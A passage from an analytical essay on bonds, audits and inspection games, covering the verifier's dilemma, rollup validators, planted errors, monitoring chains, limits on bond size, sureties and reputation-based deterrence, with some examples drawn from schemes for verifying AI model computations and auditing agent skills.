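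For this reason, the authority cannot raise the detection probability above 50 per cent, the point at which detections are highest, however much it is willing to pay. Doubling the fine lowers this limit to 25 per cent, but half the population still offends at the limit. With other distributions of gains, a heavier fine can lead to more offences. The result resembles Tsebelis's paradox but has a different cause, since the authority here would pay for more checking if it could recognise it.

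Buechel and Muehlheusser also consider inspectors who strongly dislike crime. These inspectors check so much that few people offend, and a bounty for each detection gives them a reason to check less and let offences increase. Andreozzi's *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (2004) also describes a case in which paying the checker backfires. An authority can avoid this by paying for documented checks instead of detections, if it can tell a real check from a signature on a form.

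### Information in place of commitment

Gao and colleagues compare two ways of inspecting audits. American accounting firms reviewed each other's audits of public companies until 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the task to an inspection board that fixes its procedures and resources in advance. In the model, the peer reviewer receives a private signal about whether an audit has gone wrong but cannot commit to checking, while the board can commit but has no signal.

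If the incentives of both sides are set to 0.8 on the model's scale, for example, the accountant has a 15 per cent chance of detecting a bad project when the reviewer has neither information nor commitment. The chance rises to 19 per cent under commitment and 32 per cent if the reviewer's signal is perfect. Investors prefer the reviewer if the signal is informative enough. Higher checking costs favour the board, because they make the reviewer reluctant to follow up even on well-founded suspicions.

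A cheap check provides this kind of signal. Using the cheap check from the earlier two-tier example, a checker that verifies only flagged reports breaks even when about 0.7 per cent of reports are manipulated, compared with 5.6 per cent without the cheap check. In equilibrium, the checker runs the cheap check on about 31 per cent of reports and verifies every flag. Besides saving money, the cheap check gives a checker that cannot commit in advance a reason to keep checking when manipulation is rare, at least until agents learn to avoid the flags.

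### Outsiders and the verifier's dilemma

Many blockchain systems let anyone check a report, rather than relying on an inspector like the customs office. Whoever exposes a false report receives a share of the forfeited bond. An outsider who isn't harmed by manipulation has only this reward as a reason to check. In the starting example, replacing the customs office with such an outsider doubles manipulation to 11.1 per cent.

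Raising the bounty reduces manipulation but can never eliminate it, a difficulty known as the *verifier's dilemma*. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) states this as a theorem. Suppose a verifier can report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs something. Then no system of payments has an equilibrium in which the agent and the verifiers are all honest with certainty. If the agent never cheated, a verifier who reported "success" without checking would file the same report as one who checked, and so would receive the same payment and save the cost of checking.

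The assumption that honest work always passes matters here. If verification wrongly condemned 1 per cent of honest reports and the checker received more than 5,000 each time, checking would be profitable even if every agent were honest. This would hardly be a solution, because the checker's income would come from the forfeited bonds of honest agents.

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a system in which AI agents post bonds on their work and challengers profit from exposing mistakes. They require the bond to exceed F/P, where F is the cost of a challenge and P is the estimated probability that the work contains an error, and conclude that honesty is then strictly the best choice. But P falls as agents become more honest, so the required bond rises. With a challenge cost of 50, the bond must exceed 1,000 if one result in twenty is wrong and 50 million if one in a million is. They also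 use P for a different quantity, the probability that someone challenges a wrong result. Shi and Joo recognise that challengers may lose interest when errors seem unlikely, and suggest paying some of them to investigate regardless of profit.

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, calculate how secure a rollup is when everyone acts out of self-interest. A *rollup* is an add-on to a blockchain that processes transactions off the chain and posts only the results to it, which stand unless someone challenges them within a set period. In the model, one participant posts a claim and may lie to steal all the money in the rollup. The others, called validators, can check the claim, and they lose their deposits if a false one gets through.

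Their example has $1 billion in the rollup, a $1 million deposit behind each claim, a $100,000 deposit from the validator and a check that costs $1. With a single validator, about one claim in 1.1 million is false, and the validator checks 99.9 per cent of the time. A theft succeeds about once in 1.1 billion claims, for an average loss of about 90 cents per claim. The dilemma remains, but it matters little when a check costs so much less than the deposits.

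Some of the model's other results are less intuitive:

- A rollup that holds more money is less likely to fail, because validators respond to the greater temptation by checking more often. The average loss still rises, but only towards a limit of about 91 cents.
- A larger deposit behind each claim reduces false claims and also makes validators check less. Raising it from $1 million to $100 million leaves the probability of a successful theft the same.
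- Adding validators makes the system less safe. They share the reward and rely on each other, so each checks less. With twelve of them, each checks only 44 per cent of the time. The chance that all of them miss a false claim is still about one in a thousand, but false claims are almost six times as common.
- An outsider with no deposit never checks if there is only one regular validator. The regular validator stands to lose a deposit and barely breaks even, so someone with less at risk and a smaller chance of being first cannot break even at all.

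In practice, validators receive only part of a forfeited deposit, and the system destroys the rest. Otherwise a thief whose false claim was about to fail could challenge it himself and recover the whole deposit. Destroying part of the deposit keeps R below B, which makes manipulation somewhat more common in equilibrium. Despite the third result, a few spare validators are worth having because some will be offline at any given time.

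### Planted errors

If every real agent is honest, checkers have nothing to find, so the designer can submit false reports, called *planted errors*, and reward anyone who finds them. Suppose a tenth of reports are planted, and a check costs 50 and finds 90 per cent of errors. Each check then has a 9 per cent chance of finding a planted error, so the reward must be at least 50/0.09, or about 556, to make checking worthwhile. The checker's own loss L adds no incentive here, because a planted error does no harm.

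No agent forfeits a bond over a planted error, so the designer has to pay the reward for finding it. The payment averages 50 per check whatever share of reports is planted, because rarer errors need larger rewards. Planting errors therefore doesn't make checks cheaper, but it assures the designer that someone carried them out. Verifying 18.5 per cent of genuine reports this way costs about 10.3 per genuine report, compared with 9.3 for an office that could simply keep its promise to check.

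Planted errors would also help the authority in Buechel and Muehlheusser's model. If an inspector finds 30 of 100 planted offences, the authority can estimate the inspector's detection probability at about 30 per cent, which it could never do from the count of real offenders.

Planting false reports as decoys fails if checkers can recognise them, because checkers will then look only for the decoys. Clumsy decoys make inspectors seem better at catching real manipulators than they would be. The scheme also needs someone who knows which reports were planted, removes them before they do damage and pays the rewards. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system without a trusted party has nobody to do this, so it needs further votes or committees to settle which reports were planted.

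When the work being checked is a computation, the designer can test validators' attention without using false reports. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for running AI models whose results stand unless someone challenges them. Before a result is public, each validator must run it and their own address through a hash function. If the output falls below a certain number, the validator must respond or face a penalty. A validator who has not run the model cannot tell whether a response is due.

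Checking is then worthwhile if the probability of having to respond, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the cost of running the model. Conway and colleagues put this cost at $0.001 for a 1,000-token reply from GPT-3.5, an older language model. With a response due one time in a thousand and a penalty of $1, they estimate that the scheme adds $0.002 to the cost of each request. The expected penalty is then $0.001, which only equals the cost of running the model, so the penalty would have to be slightly larger. The estimate also leaves out the cost of rerunning the model, which someone must cover if validators are to take part. In a similar scheme by Mamageishvili and Felten, which pays validators for responding, the smallest possible average payment approaches the full cost of checking.

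This test works only for tasks with one exact answer that anybody can reproduce, so it could not show whether an officer had looked carefully inside a container.

### Checking the checkers

When nobody knows the right answer, a designer can pay checkers based on how their reports compare, which economists call *peer prediction*. Paying for agreement alone works poorly when nearly all reports are honest, because two lazy checkers who approve everything will always agree. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine peer prediction with planted errors.

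In a simplified version, two checkers examine the same report without communicating. A tenth of reports contain a planted error, and each check costs 50 and finds 90 per cent of errors. If both checkers flag an error, each receives 640. If only one does, each loses 100, and if neither does, no money changes hands. When the other checker is expected to be diligent, checking honestly roughly breaks even, approving everything without looking loses 9 on average, and flagging an error every time loses about 33. The payments depend only on what the two checkers flag, so nobody needs to reveal which errors were planted.

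The weakness is that each checker's reason to check depends on expecting the other to check. If one approves everything, the other's best response is to do the same, and two checkers who agree to report an error every time would collect 640 each for no work. Zhao and colleagues also base their guarantees on the other verifiers being honest, though they design their payments to withstand a limited number of malicious ones.

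A more traditional answer is to appoint someone to check the checker, and then someone to check that person. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies such a chain. The first monitor investigates a possible crime and may accuse the suspect. A second monitor investigates whether the accusation had a basis, a third investigates the second, and so on until someone makes no accusation. Investigations are costly and sometimes miss wrongdoing, and monitors care only about money. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit and neighbours in the chain can bribe each other, no monitor ever investigates truthfully.

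The proof relies on two requirements. A monitor's reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as that person's penalty, or the two would do better to hide the discovery and share the savings. The penalty for a baseless accusation must also be larger than the reward for making one, because the next monitor might not detect it. Each reward must therefore exceed the one before. If investigations succeed 90 per cent of the time and every later monitor is truthful, rewards have to grow by at least 11 per cent per step. A reward of 500 at the first step becomes more than 1,400 after ten steps and about 97,000 after fifty. The chain will rarely get that far, but the first monitors' honesty depends on what would happen if it did.

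Leonid Hurwicz proposed arranging the monitors in a circle, so that A checks C, who checks B, who checks A. Strulovici doubts that this would work, because people who indirectly control their own monitors could easily collude. His own theorem may leave a more useful option, because it assumes that nobody investigates a monitor who reports finding nothing. When he drops this assumption, he can prove the impossibility only if investigations miss wrongdoing more than half the time. So if investigations detect wrongdoing 90 per cent of the time, a system that also re-examines some clean reports might work with limited rewards. A chain can also end with a monitor who would investigate honestly without a reward, and Strulovici takes his result as evidence that institutions need such people.

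## Limits on the size of the bond

The safe stake threshold is proportional to the bond, so a designer who wants to protect a larger gain might simply ask for more money. Honest agents can refuse to post it, however. An honest agent who earns a profit of π on each report loses an average of qB to wrongful forfeiture and κB to capital cost. Taking part is worthwhile only if the profit covers both, which means

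B ≤ π / (q + κ).

Suppose the profit is 10 per report and the capital cost is 0.01. The checker verifies 20 per cent of reports, detects 90 per cent of manipulation and wrongly condemns 1 per cent of honest reports, so p = 0.18 and q = 0.002. The largest bond an honest agent will accept is then about 833. This limits the safe gain to about 181 if detection cancels the gain and 148 if the agent keeps it. In the earlier example, the least-cost bond for a gain of 400 was 1,091, which this honest agent would refuse.

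| Case | Largest acceptable bond | Safe stake threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 833 | 181 |
| Profit of 20 per report | 1,667 | 362 |
| No wrongful forfeiture | 1,000 | 220 |
| Verification wrongly condemns 10% of honest reports | 333 | 65 |
| Audit rate of 50% | 667 | 539 |
| Capital cost of 0.002 | 2,500 | 543 |

When audits are more frequent, honest agents accept only a smaller bond, because they face more chances of a false finding. The largest safe gain still rises, because the probability of being caught grows much faster than the bond shrinks. If capital cost nothing and agents kept their gains, the two effects would cancel exactly, and the largest safe gain would be 890 at any audit rate.

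Better pay also raises the limit, but it is expensive. Deterring an agent who could gain 500 by cheating takes a bond of about 2,300 at the original audit rate, and an honest agent will post that much only if the profit is about 28 per report. Qazi gives the example of a network in which honest service costs a provider 10 per period, the provider could earn 2 elsewhere, and the bond cannot exceed 10. Wrongful forfeiture and capital cost add 1.5, so the network has to pay at least 13.5. Deterrence requires a penalty of 20, so the largest bond provides only half of it, and the rest has to come from the threat of lower future earnings.

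A large bond that drives out honest agents without deterring manipulation is worse than a moderate one. At a bond of 1,000, the honest agent in the example loses 2 per report and leaves, while an agent who can gain 300 by lying stays because they still make about 66 per report after allowing for the risk of forfeiture.

### Agents who cannot pay

Some agents would accept the bond but can't afford it. Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" if they have too little wealth to pay for the harm they cause, and Steven Shavell analysed the resulting incentives in the 1980s. Polinsky and Shavell's model caps fines at the offender's wealth, so people whose wealth is less than the harm they would cause offend too often, even when the authority catches every offender.

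A bond has a tighter limit than a fine because the agent must post it before making any gain. An agent with savings of 300 who gains 200 by lying could in principle pay a fine of 500, but could not have posted a bond of more than 300. At the audit rate in the example, a bond of 300 deters lying only for gains of up to 65.

A single large bond for everyone therefore excludes small honest firms along with dishonest ones. The designer can instead let agents choose their own bonds and limit which reports they may submit based on the bond. An agent who posts 200 could submit only reports with a gain at stake below 43. This keeps small agents in the market but confines them to small jobs, and it does not work where even the smallest job is valuable. Qazi describes a related conflict, in which a high cost of entry stops cheats from returning under a new name after a penalty but also falls on honest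 newcomers.

A mining company can extract the ore, pay out the profits and dissolve before it restores the land, leaving no assets to pay for the work. Regulators therefore require a *reclamation bond* before digging starts. The bond has to cover the eventual cost of restoration, but it does not have to be several times the gain, as it does when detection is rare, because regulators can detect an abandoned pit without random audits. If the regulator sets the bond at an estimated €7 million and restoration turns out to cost €10 million, a company with no other assets saves €3 million by abandoning the site. If the regulator relies on the company's own estimate, the company has an incentive to understate the cost.

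### Penalties for honest mistakes

The participation limit assumes that all honest agents face the same risk of wrongful forfeiture. In work that requires judgement, some honest agents make more mistakes than others, and a heavy penalty drives out the less accurate ones first. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, measured this effect in a simulation. They propose a registry for "skills", which are packages of instructions and software tools that AI agents load. Auditors post bonds and vote on whether each skill is safe. Those who vote with the final consensus earn a reward, and those who vote against it lose the base reward multiplied by a "slash coefficient".

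Shen and colleagues varied this coefficient from 0.25 to 4 and simulated auditors whose votes were right between 55 and 100 per cent of the time. Each run lasted 600 rounds, with a base reward of 0.56 credits and a starting balance of 200. At a coefficient of 1.5, auditors who were right only 65 per cent of the time could make money. At 4, auditors who were right 80 per cent of the time lost 64.71 credits, almost a third of their starting balance. Shen and colleagues chose 2 and consider values from 2 to 3 reasonable.

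An auditor who receives the full base reward breaks even at an accuracy of γ/(1 + γ), where γ is the coefficient. That is 67 per cent for a coefficient of 2 and 80 per cent for 4. Auditors in the simulation who were right 80 per cent of the time lost money at 4 because rewards rise with reputation while the penalty is the same for everyone. Newcomers earn a tenth of the base reward, so at a coefficient of 2 they have to be right about 95 per cent of the time to break even on each vote, until a better reputation raises their reward. The starting pay is deliberately low to make it unprofitable to flood the committee with fake identities, but honest newcomers bear the cost. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a similar proposal for auditing the reasoning of AI models, makes the penalty depend on reputation as well.

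Auditors in the registry may also abstain. If abstaining is free, a newcomer who cares only about immediate income should vote only when at least 95 per cent sure, and so should avoid the difficult cases for which a committee is most useful. The rules also favour caution because auditors who approve a skill lose money and reputation if it later turns out to be malicious, but face no matching later penalty for rejecting a harmless one. The simulated auditors have a fixed accuracy and do not pick their cases, so the simulation shows how much auditors lose through mistakes but not how many would respond by avoiding hard cases or leaving.

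### Becker and Stigler's bond and the puzzle of its rarity

Becker and Stigler's 1974 scheme, the best-known proposal for a large bond, reduces the bond's cost to enforcers by paying them interest on it while they serve. They post the bond when they take the job and get it back at retirement if they have behaved honestly. Suppose a customs officer could gain €5,000 from a bribe, but an investigator would catch him 25 per cent of the time, and he would then lose the bribe, the job and the bond. A bond of €15,000 is just enough, because a 25 per cent chance of losing €15,000 offsets a 75 per cent chance of keeping €5,000. At 5 per cent interest, the bond earns him €750 a year.

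The office can create the same incentives through wages. It pays the officer €15,000 above the market wage in his last year and about €714 above it in every earlier year. At 5 per cent interest, the extra pay is worth €15,000 on the day he starts, so the office can recover its full cost by charging him an entrance fee of that amount. The large payment comes in the last year because an officer about to retire has no future wages to lose.

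Paying interest on the bond removes most of the capital cost, which is the tighter constraint in the participation example. The agent still bears the difference between what the money costs them and the interest they receive. An officer who takes the €15,000 from a savings account loses almost nothing, but one who borrows it at 15 per cent and receives 5 per cent pays a net €1,500 a year to hold the job, even if they are honest.

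Employers rarely ask for such bonds. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, explain why this is surprising. Their simplest model applies Becker's argument for large penalties to the workplace. In the model, ordinary management exposes some dishonest workers anyway, and a larger bond costs the firm nothing because honest workers get it back. The firm should therefore rely on the bond and spend nothing on monitoring.

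Firms spent heavily on monitoring. Dickens and colleagues report that about 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and that businesses spent some $12 billion a year on security. Bank of America had 20 people and a budget of about $1 million a year to monitor 3,500 employees in its credit card division. Companies checked every expense claim, although the theory recommends spot checks and severe penalties. Even so, estimates of employee theft ranged from $15 billion to $56 billion a year.

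Dickens and colleagues consider several explanations:

- **Mistakes.** Firms may monitor carefully so that honest workers don't lose their bonds. But a firm could rely on a rare test that never condemns the innocent and make the bond larger. Workers also objected strongly to computer monitoring, even though it was more accurate, which would be odd if monitoring existed mainly to protect them.
- **Lack of cash.** This explains why bonds might be small but not why they are absent. Most workers have some savings, and firms could also pay new employees nothing at first.
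- **The law.** English and American courts refuse to enforce a contract term that charges more for a breach than the loss it caused. At a catch probability of 18 per cent, a bond has to be about 4.6 times the gain, so if the employer's loss equals the worker's gain, a court would probably call the bond a penalty. Dismissal does not count as one, even when it costs the worker far more than the firm lost.
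- **Morale.** A demand for a bond tells workers that the firm distrusts them, and managers may be unwilling to impose a punishment that seems out of proportion. Workers who resent the arrangement may do less than they would have done without it.

Dickens and colleagues favour the last explanation, though they think the law also plays some part. They argue that if courts were the main obstacle, there would be many cases about where the limit lies in employment contracts, and they found few. Their evidence for the importance of morale is mostly indirect. It comes from personnel textbooks, surveys about fairness and everyday observation, not from firms that tried bonds and gave them up.

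The explanation is consistent with where deposits are common. Firms that rent out bicycles and cars ask for deposits, partly because they can't easily refuse a careless customer's future business and have no workplace loyalty to damage. Blockchain services resemble rental firms more than employers. They deal with strangers who can return under another name, and their software carries out the forfeiture without a court's approval.

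### The holder's reason to find fault

Dickens and colleagues also discuss the explanation that workers don't trust the firm with their money. A firm that holds the bond can gain by falsely accusing a worker of shirking. If its inspections sometimes produce false positives, it can also profit by inspecting more often than it promised. Any checker who keeps forfeited bonds has the same incentives, and they grow with the size of the bond.

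Such a checker is in much the same position as the agent, since it too can gain from a false report. Suppose an independent body uncovers a fabricated finding with probability r, returns the bond to the agent and fines the checker an amount F. Fabrication doesn't pay if

F ≥ (1 − r)B / r.

With a bond of 833, the fine must be at least 833 if the body uncovers half of all fabrications, and about 3,330 if it uncovers only one in five. Raising the bond without raising this fine makes honest agents less safe from the checker.

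Public agencies that keep what they collect have a similar incentive. Lemos and Minzner (2014), in *For-Profit Public Enforcement*, examine whether keeping the money leads agencies to enforce more, seek different remedies and compete with each other. More enforcement is welcome if agencies would otherwise do too little, as with the checker who has no reason to look, but the agencies are rewarded for false findings as well as true ones.

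Individual officers can also exploit a large bond. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) analyse enforcers who take bribes to overlook offences, extort money from innocent people or frame them. If a guilty person can avoid a $10,000 fine with a bribe of half that amount, the fine deters no more than a $5,000 fine would without bribery. Doubling the fine to $20,000 would restore the original deterrent, unless it was already at its maximum. A bond at the participation limit cannot be increased in this way. An honest importer might pay an officer almost the full value of the bond to avoid a false accusation.

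A common suggestion is to give forfeited money to someone else, as baseball teams do when they donate players' fines to charity. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because an employer who gains nothing from the forfeiture can still threaten it to demand harder work or lower pay. They ask whether a reader would trust them with $10,000 that they could give away but not keep. Destroying the money, as some blockchain systems do, removes the profit from a false finding but still leaves the checker able to threaten one. It also removes the checker's reward for finding real manipulation.

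The threat is useful only to someone who wants something from the agent. A better protection may therefore be to let people with no other dealings with the agent, such as a panel drawn by lot, decide on forfeiture. Shen and colleagues divide the money instead. When a second audit overturns an approval, 30 per cent of the penalties goes to the person who supplied the evidence, 40 per cent to the auditors who voted against approval, and 30 per cent to a common treasury. They gave the dissenting auditors only part of the penalties so that nobody would hold back evidence in the hope of a larger payment.

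It is unclear how much distrust of the bondholder matters in practice. Dickens and colleagues argue that large, established firms have reputations to protect, so workers should trust them with larger bonds and accept lower wages from them. Large firms actually pay higher wages, which suggests that something else limits bonds first in ordinary employment. This evidence gives agents little reason to trust a new or anonymous bondholder.

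### Pricing a bond from the cost of an answer

A designer can avoid a very large bond if detection is almost certain. Optimism, which develops software for rollups, took this approach in its "dispute game", where participants argue over whether a claim about the rollup's transactions is correct. *Incentivizing honesty and participation in the OP Stack’s Fault Proof System* (Taiwo, 2024) describes the initial bond design, in which every move requires a bond and the bond on a wrong claim goes to a participant who countered it. The size of the bond depends on how much an opponent must pay for the computation needed to answer the claim, not on how much money someone could steal with a false claim.

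The opening claim requires a bond of 0.08 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. This is the price of 400,000 units of computation ("gas") at a fee set well above the usual level, so that the reward still covers an honest challenger's costs if fees rise. Answering a claim at the deepest level, 73 steps down, can take 200 million units. If only that last bond were high, an attacker could make cheap false claims one level above it and force honest players to post far more than he did. The design therefore raises the bond by the same percentage at each level. With these figures, the increase is about 9 per cent and the last bond is 40 ETH.

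A bond of 0.08 ETH would be far too small under an ordinary audit scheme. For it to deter a false claim worth 1,000 ETH, the chance that nobody successfully challenges the claim must be below about one in 12,500. Optimism can aim for odds this low because anyone may check a claim and a successful challenge cancels the theft. The security comes from the near certainty that an honest challenger is watching, while the bond mainly pays for the challenge and discourages spam.

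Challengers' limited wealth can also weaken this system, since a bond that honest challengers cannot afford lowers the catch probability. A dispute that goes through every level ties up about 490 ETH, roughly half of it from the honest side. Taiwo warns that false claims will go unchallenged if dishonest players can outspend honest ones, and recommends keeping bonds as low as possible so that more people can take part. Taiwo acknowledges that the design uses capital inefficiently and presents it as a starting point.

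### Partial forfeiture and appeals

The checker could take only part of the bond to reassure honest agents who fear losing all of it by mistake, but doing this in every case makes matters worse. If the checker in the participation example takes half, honest agents will post up to 909 instead of 833, but only about 455 is at risk, and the threshold falls from 181 to 99. Qazi concludes that, in general, a designer should take the whole of a smaller bond, because agents pay for all the capital they lock up but are deterred only by the part they can lose.

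Partial forfeiture works better when it depends on the evidence. Suppose verification wrongly condemns 20 per cent of honest reports, always on ambiguous evidence, and a third of its correct findings also rest on ambiguous evidence. If every finding forfeits the bond, honest agents will post only 200 and the threshold is about 34. If the checker cancels every condemned report but takes the bond only when the evidence is conclusive, honest agents will post up to 1,000, ignoring the profit they lose on cancelled reports, and the threshold rises to about 146. With the original error rate of 1 per cent, the same rule would lower the threshold from 181 to 146, because it would remove a third of the deterrent to prevent a rare mistake.

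Appeals can correct mistakes without giving up the penalty if they distinguish innocent agents from guilty ones. Suppose a second hearing clears 80 per cent of the honest agents whom the checker condemned. If it also clears 5 per cent of the manipulators, the threshold rises from 181 to about 198, before counting the cost of the hearings. If it clears 15 per cent of the manipulators, the threshold falls to about 173. There are usually more manipulators to clear by mistake than honest agents to clear correctly, because verification condemns far more manipulated reports than honest ones when it examines equal numbers of each.

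An agent will appeal only if the chance of success times the bond is more than the cost of the hearing. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of recovering a bond of 833 will not request a hearing that costs 700. Cheap appeals therefore matter most to small agents, and the prospect of an appeal also discourages checkers from fabricating findings.

### Sureties who post the bond

An agent who lacks the money can pay a *surety*, usually an insurer or a bank, to guarantee the bond. If the agent forfeits, the surety pays the checker and then tries to recover the money from the agent. Because few agents forfeit at the same time, one reserve can back many bonds. If this reduces the capital cost from 0.01 to 0.002, the largest possible bond in the participation example rises from 833 to 2,500.

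The larger bond compensates victims better, but it adds no deterrence for an agent who has nothing more to lose. If the agent owns only 300, the surety can recover no more than that and bears the risk of losing the other 2,200. The threshold for this agent is therefore still about 65.

This gives the surety a reason to investigate its customers. Suppose 5 per cent of applicants would manipulate every report. A surety that cannot identify them loses an average of about 24 per report, more than twice an honest agent's profit, so no honest agent could afford the premium. If it turns these applicants away, its average loss falls to 4.4. A surety that can inspect accounts, visit premises or ask previous customers may be able to identify them more cheaply than the checker could. However, the same profit of 10 per report must also cover the cost of investigating, so the bond would have to be somewhat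 smaller than 2,500.

A surety also has the money and experience to contest a wrongful forfeiture, so it can help restrain a checker who profits from finding fault. But its interests differ from those of the people the bond protects. The surety loses money only when the checker finds manipulation, so it gains nothing by exposing a customer whose lies always pass the checks, and it has as much reason to contest a correct finding as a mistaken one.

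## Repeated reports, reputation and changing audit rates

An importer who ships every month sees which containers the officers open and can adjust to the pattern, but also has future shipments to lose. Repetition therefore gives a dishonest agent both better information and a stronger reason to behave, and the safe stake threshold depends on which effect is larger.

### Inspections the agent can count

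Suppose the customs office may inspect one importer m times in n months, and the importer plans at most one false declaration. This is Dresher's problem, scored here as von Stengel scores it. An undetected lie gains the importer 1. A detected lie costs x and ends the game. Let v(n, m) be the importer's expected gain with n months and m inspections left. The importer's result this month is then:

| | Importer is honest | Importer lies |
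|---|---|---|
| Office inspects | v(n − 1, m − 1) | −x |
| Office does not inspect | v(n − 1, m) | 1 |

With no inspections left, the importer lies safely and v is 1. If the office can inspect in every remaining month, the importer stays honest and v is 0. In between, the office inspects with the probability y that makes honesty and lying equally attractive:

y·v(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − y)·v(n − 1, m) = (1 − y) − yx.

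Each value depends only on values for one month fewer, so the game can be solved backwards from the last month.

The smallest case has two months and one inspection. If the office inspects in the first month, the importer can lie safely in the second, so v(1, 0) = 1. If the office waits, it will inspect in the second month, so v(1, 1) = 0. The equation becomes y = 1 − y − yx, which gives

y = 1 / (2 + x).

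The importer's expected gain is the same number. Both figures are 1/3 when the penalty equals the gain from lying, as in the game of the smuggler and the patrol, and fall to 1/11 when the penalty is nine times the gain. The heavier penalty makes an early lie riskier, so the office can more often save its inspection for the second month.

Von Stengel's solution for any number of months and inspections is

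v(n, m) = C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0)xᵐ + C(n, 1)xᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i months out of n. With one inspection this is (n − 1)/(n + x). Over ten months, with a penalty of nine times the gain, the importer still expects 9/19 of the gain, or 47 per cent. The office's best plan is to inspect in each of the first nine months with probability 1/19 and in the last with probability 10/19. The importer can simply wait, and in nine cases out of nineteen the inspection comes early and leaves at least one safe month. Even a penalty of 99 times the gain leaves an expected gain of 8 per cent.

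A monthly lottery does much better. If the office inspects each month with probability one tenth, it makes one inspection in ten months on average, but the importer risks inspection every month. The expected gain from a lie is then 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and any penalty above 9 makes it a loss. Announcing the inspection plan in advance cannot replace the lottery, because it keeps the importer honest only while inspections remain.

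A lottery's disadvantage is that the office cannot know its exact workload. The office can get much the same protection by sharing one stock of inspections among many importers, none of whom sees the others' containers. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspection instead of a fixed number, with a public random draw.

Von Stengel's model also allows several lies with different gains, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb. If the penalty for each lie is proportional to its gain, the office's best plan does not depend on how many lies the agent intends or has already told. The office can therefore follow the plan without knowing what happened in months when it did not inspect. Von Stengel proves that proportional penalties are necessary for this result. A fixed bond is not proportional to the gains, so the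 best plan then depends on lies that the office never saw.

### Future income as a bond

A caught agent may lose future work as well as the bond. Suppose an honest agent earns 10 per report before paying for the bond, the capital cost is 0.01, and honest agents never lose the bond by mistake. Let the *discount factor* δ be what one unit of income from the next report is worth today, allowing for impatience and for the chance that the work ends. An agent whom the checker expels then loses

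B + δ(10 − 0.01B) / (1 − δ),

and this total takes the place of the bond in the threshold formulas.

| Bond | Total loss at δ = 0.99 | Total loss at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 190 |
| 500 | 995 | 595 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the catch probability is 0.18 and detection cancels the gain, future income alone deters the first agent from cheating for gains up to about 217, but the second only for gains up to about 42. A bond of 1,000 adds little for the first agent because it uses up the whole profit, so it mostly replaces the future income that it destroys. Bonds are more useful against agents who may soon leave.

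Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, apply the idea to a system that divides the revenue from AI-generated images among the people who supplied data, models and prompts. Operators who run the computations post bonds, face random checks and earn more as their records improve. The more future income they would lose if caught cheating, the smaller the bond they need. Shi and colleagues say a small bond is enough once this lost income equals the computing cost that cheating saves, but this ignores the chance that cheating goes undetected. If cheating saves 0.4 of the payment for a job and the checker examines one job in ten, an operator with no bond profits from cheating unless being caught would mean losing three payments of future income as well as the payment for the job.

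### A ladder of pay

Expulsion is harsh where honest agents sometimes fail a check. In Qazi's model of infrastructure networks, a provider who fails forfeits the bond and drops to the bottom of a ladder of probation tiers, then climbs one tier after each period without a failure. Pay depends on the tier. If the network takes the whole bond at each failure, honesty is the best choice in every tier exactly when

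B + δΦ ≥ Γ.

Here Γ is the deterrence ratio, the largest gain per unit of added risk among the available manipulations. Φ is the future earnings a provider loses by failing a check instead of passing it, in the tier where that loss is smallest. The bond must therefore be at least Γ − δΦ. The lowest tier determines this minimum, because a provider there has the least standing left to lose.

In Qazi's example of a network whose largest bond supplies only half of the necessary penalty of 20, the other 10 must come from the ladder. With δ at 0.95, the network has to pay providers in good standing about 10.5 more per period than those on probation, or 24.0 instead of 13.5. Honest providers fail 5 per cent of the time, so they spend 95 per cent of their time in good standing and earn 23.5 on average. If the network could ask for a bond of 20, it could pay everyone 15. Relying on reputation lets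 providers post less capital, but the network pays them 8.5 more per period on average.

Lengthening probation raises the required bond if every probation tier pays the same. With three such tiers and the same pay gap, a provider who has just failed gains little by passing the next check, because two more periods of low pay still follow. Φ drops from about 10.5 to 8.6, and the required bond rises from 10 to 11.9. Qazi proves that a single probation tier is cheapest, unless something outside the model requires more tiers.

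Permanent expulsion would need a much smaller premium. With the same figures, a provider who could never return would have enough to lose if the job paid about 1 per period more than the minimum needed to attract honest providers. But the network would then expel honest providers after twenty periods on average, and the threat works only if expelled providers cannot return.

### The last period

The threat of losing future income does not deter an agent who knows that the current period is the last. Qazi's condition then reduces to B ≥ Γ, and the bond in the example has to be 20 instead of 10. If each period might be the last but the agent cannot tell which, the risk does less harm because it only lowers δ.

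The discount factor δ depends heavily on how often agents leave. Shang and colleagues, who study operators paid to run AI models, report that 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of operators leave each day and that the daily cost of capital is tiny. These figures imply a daily discount factor between about 0.985 and 0.995, but the paper uses 0.92 to 0.98, which makes operators look less patient than its own data suggest.

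How far cheating spreads back from the last period depends on who sets the premium for good standing. In Qazi's model, software pays a fixed amount for each tier, so a provider in the second-last period still wants to enter the last one in good standing. If customers set the premium, they will not pay extra in a last period when they expect cheating. The provider then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning can remove the incentive to be honest in every earlier period.

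Agents can also choose their own last period by cheating and then leaving. The usual protection is to hold the bond for some time after they leave. Shang and colleagues propose a lock-up of 200 rounds in which the amount at risk falls steadily to zero, so a finding halfway through can take at most half the bond. They simulated this together with other measures. When a finding cost at least 20 per cent of the bond, an operator who cheated and left earned 1.2 per cent less than an honest one, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. An operator who stayed and cheated at the most profitable steady rate still earned 2.9 per cent more than an honest one.

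Withheld pay has an advantage over reputation when an agent is leaving, because the agent gives up future income anyway but still wants the money already earned. The large payment that Becker and Stigler propose for an officer's final year uses the same principle.

### Audits that rise with suspicion

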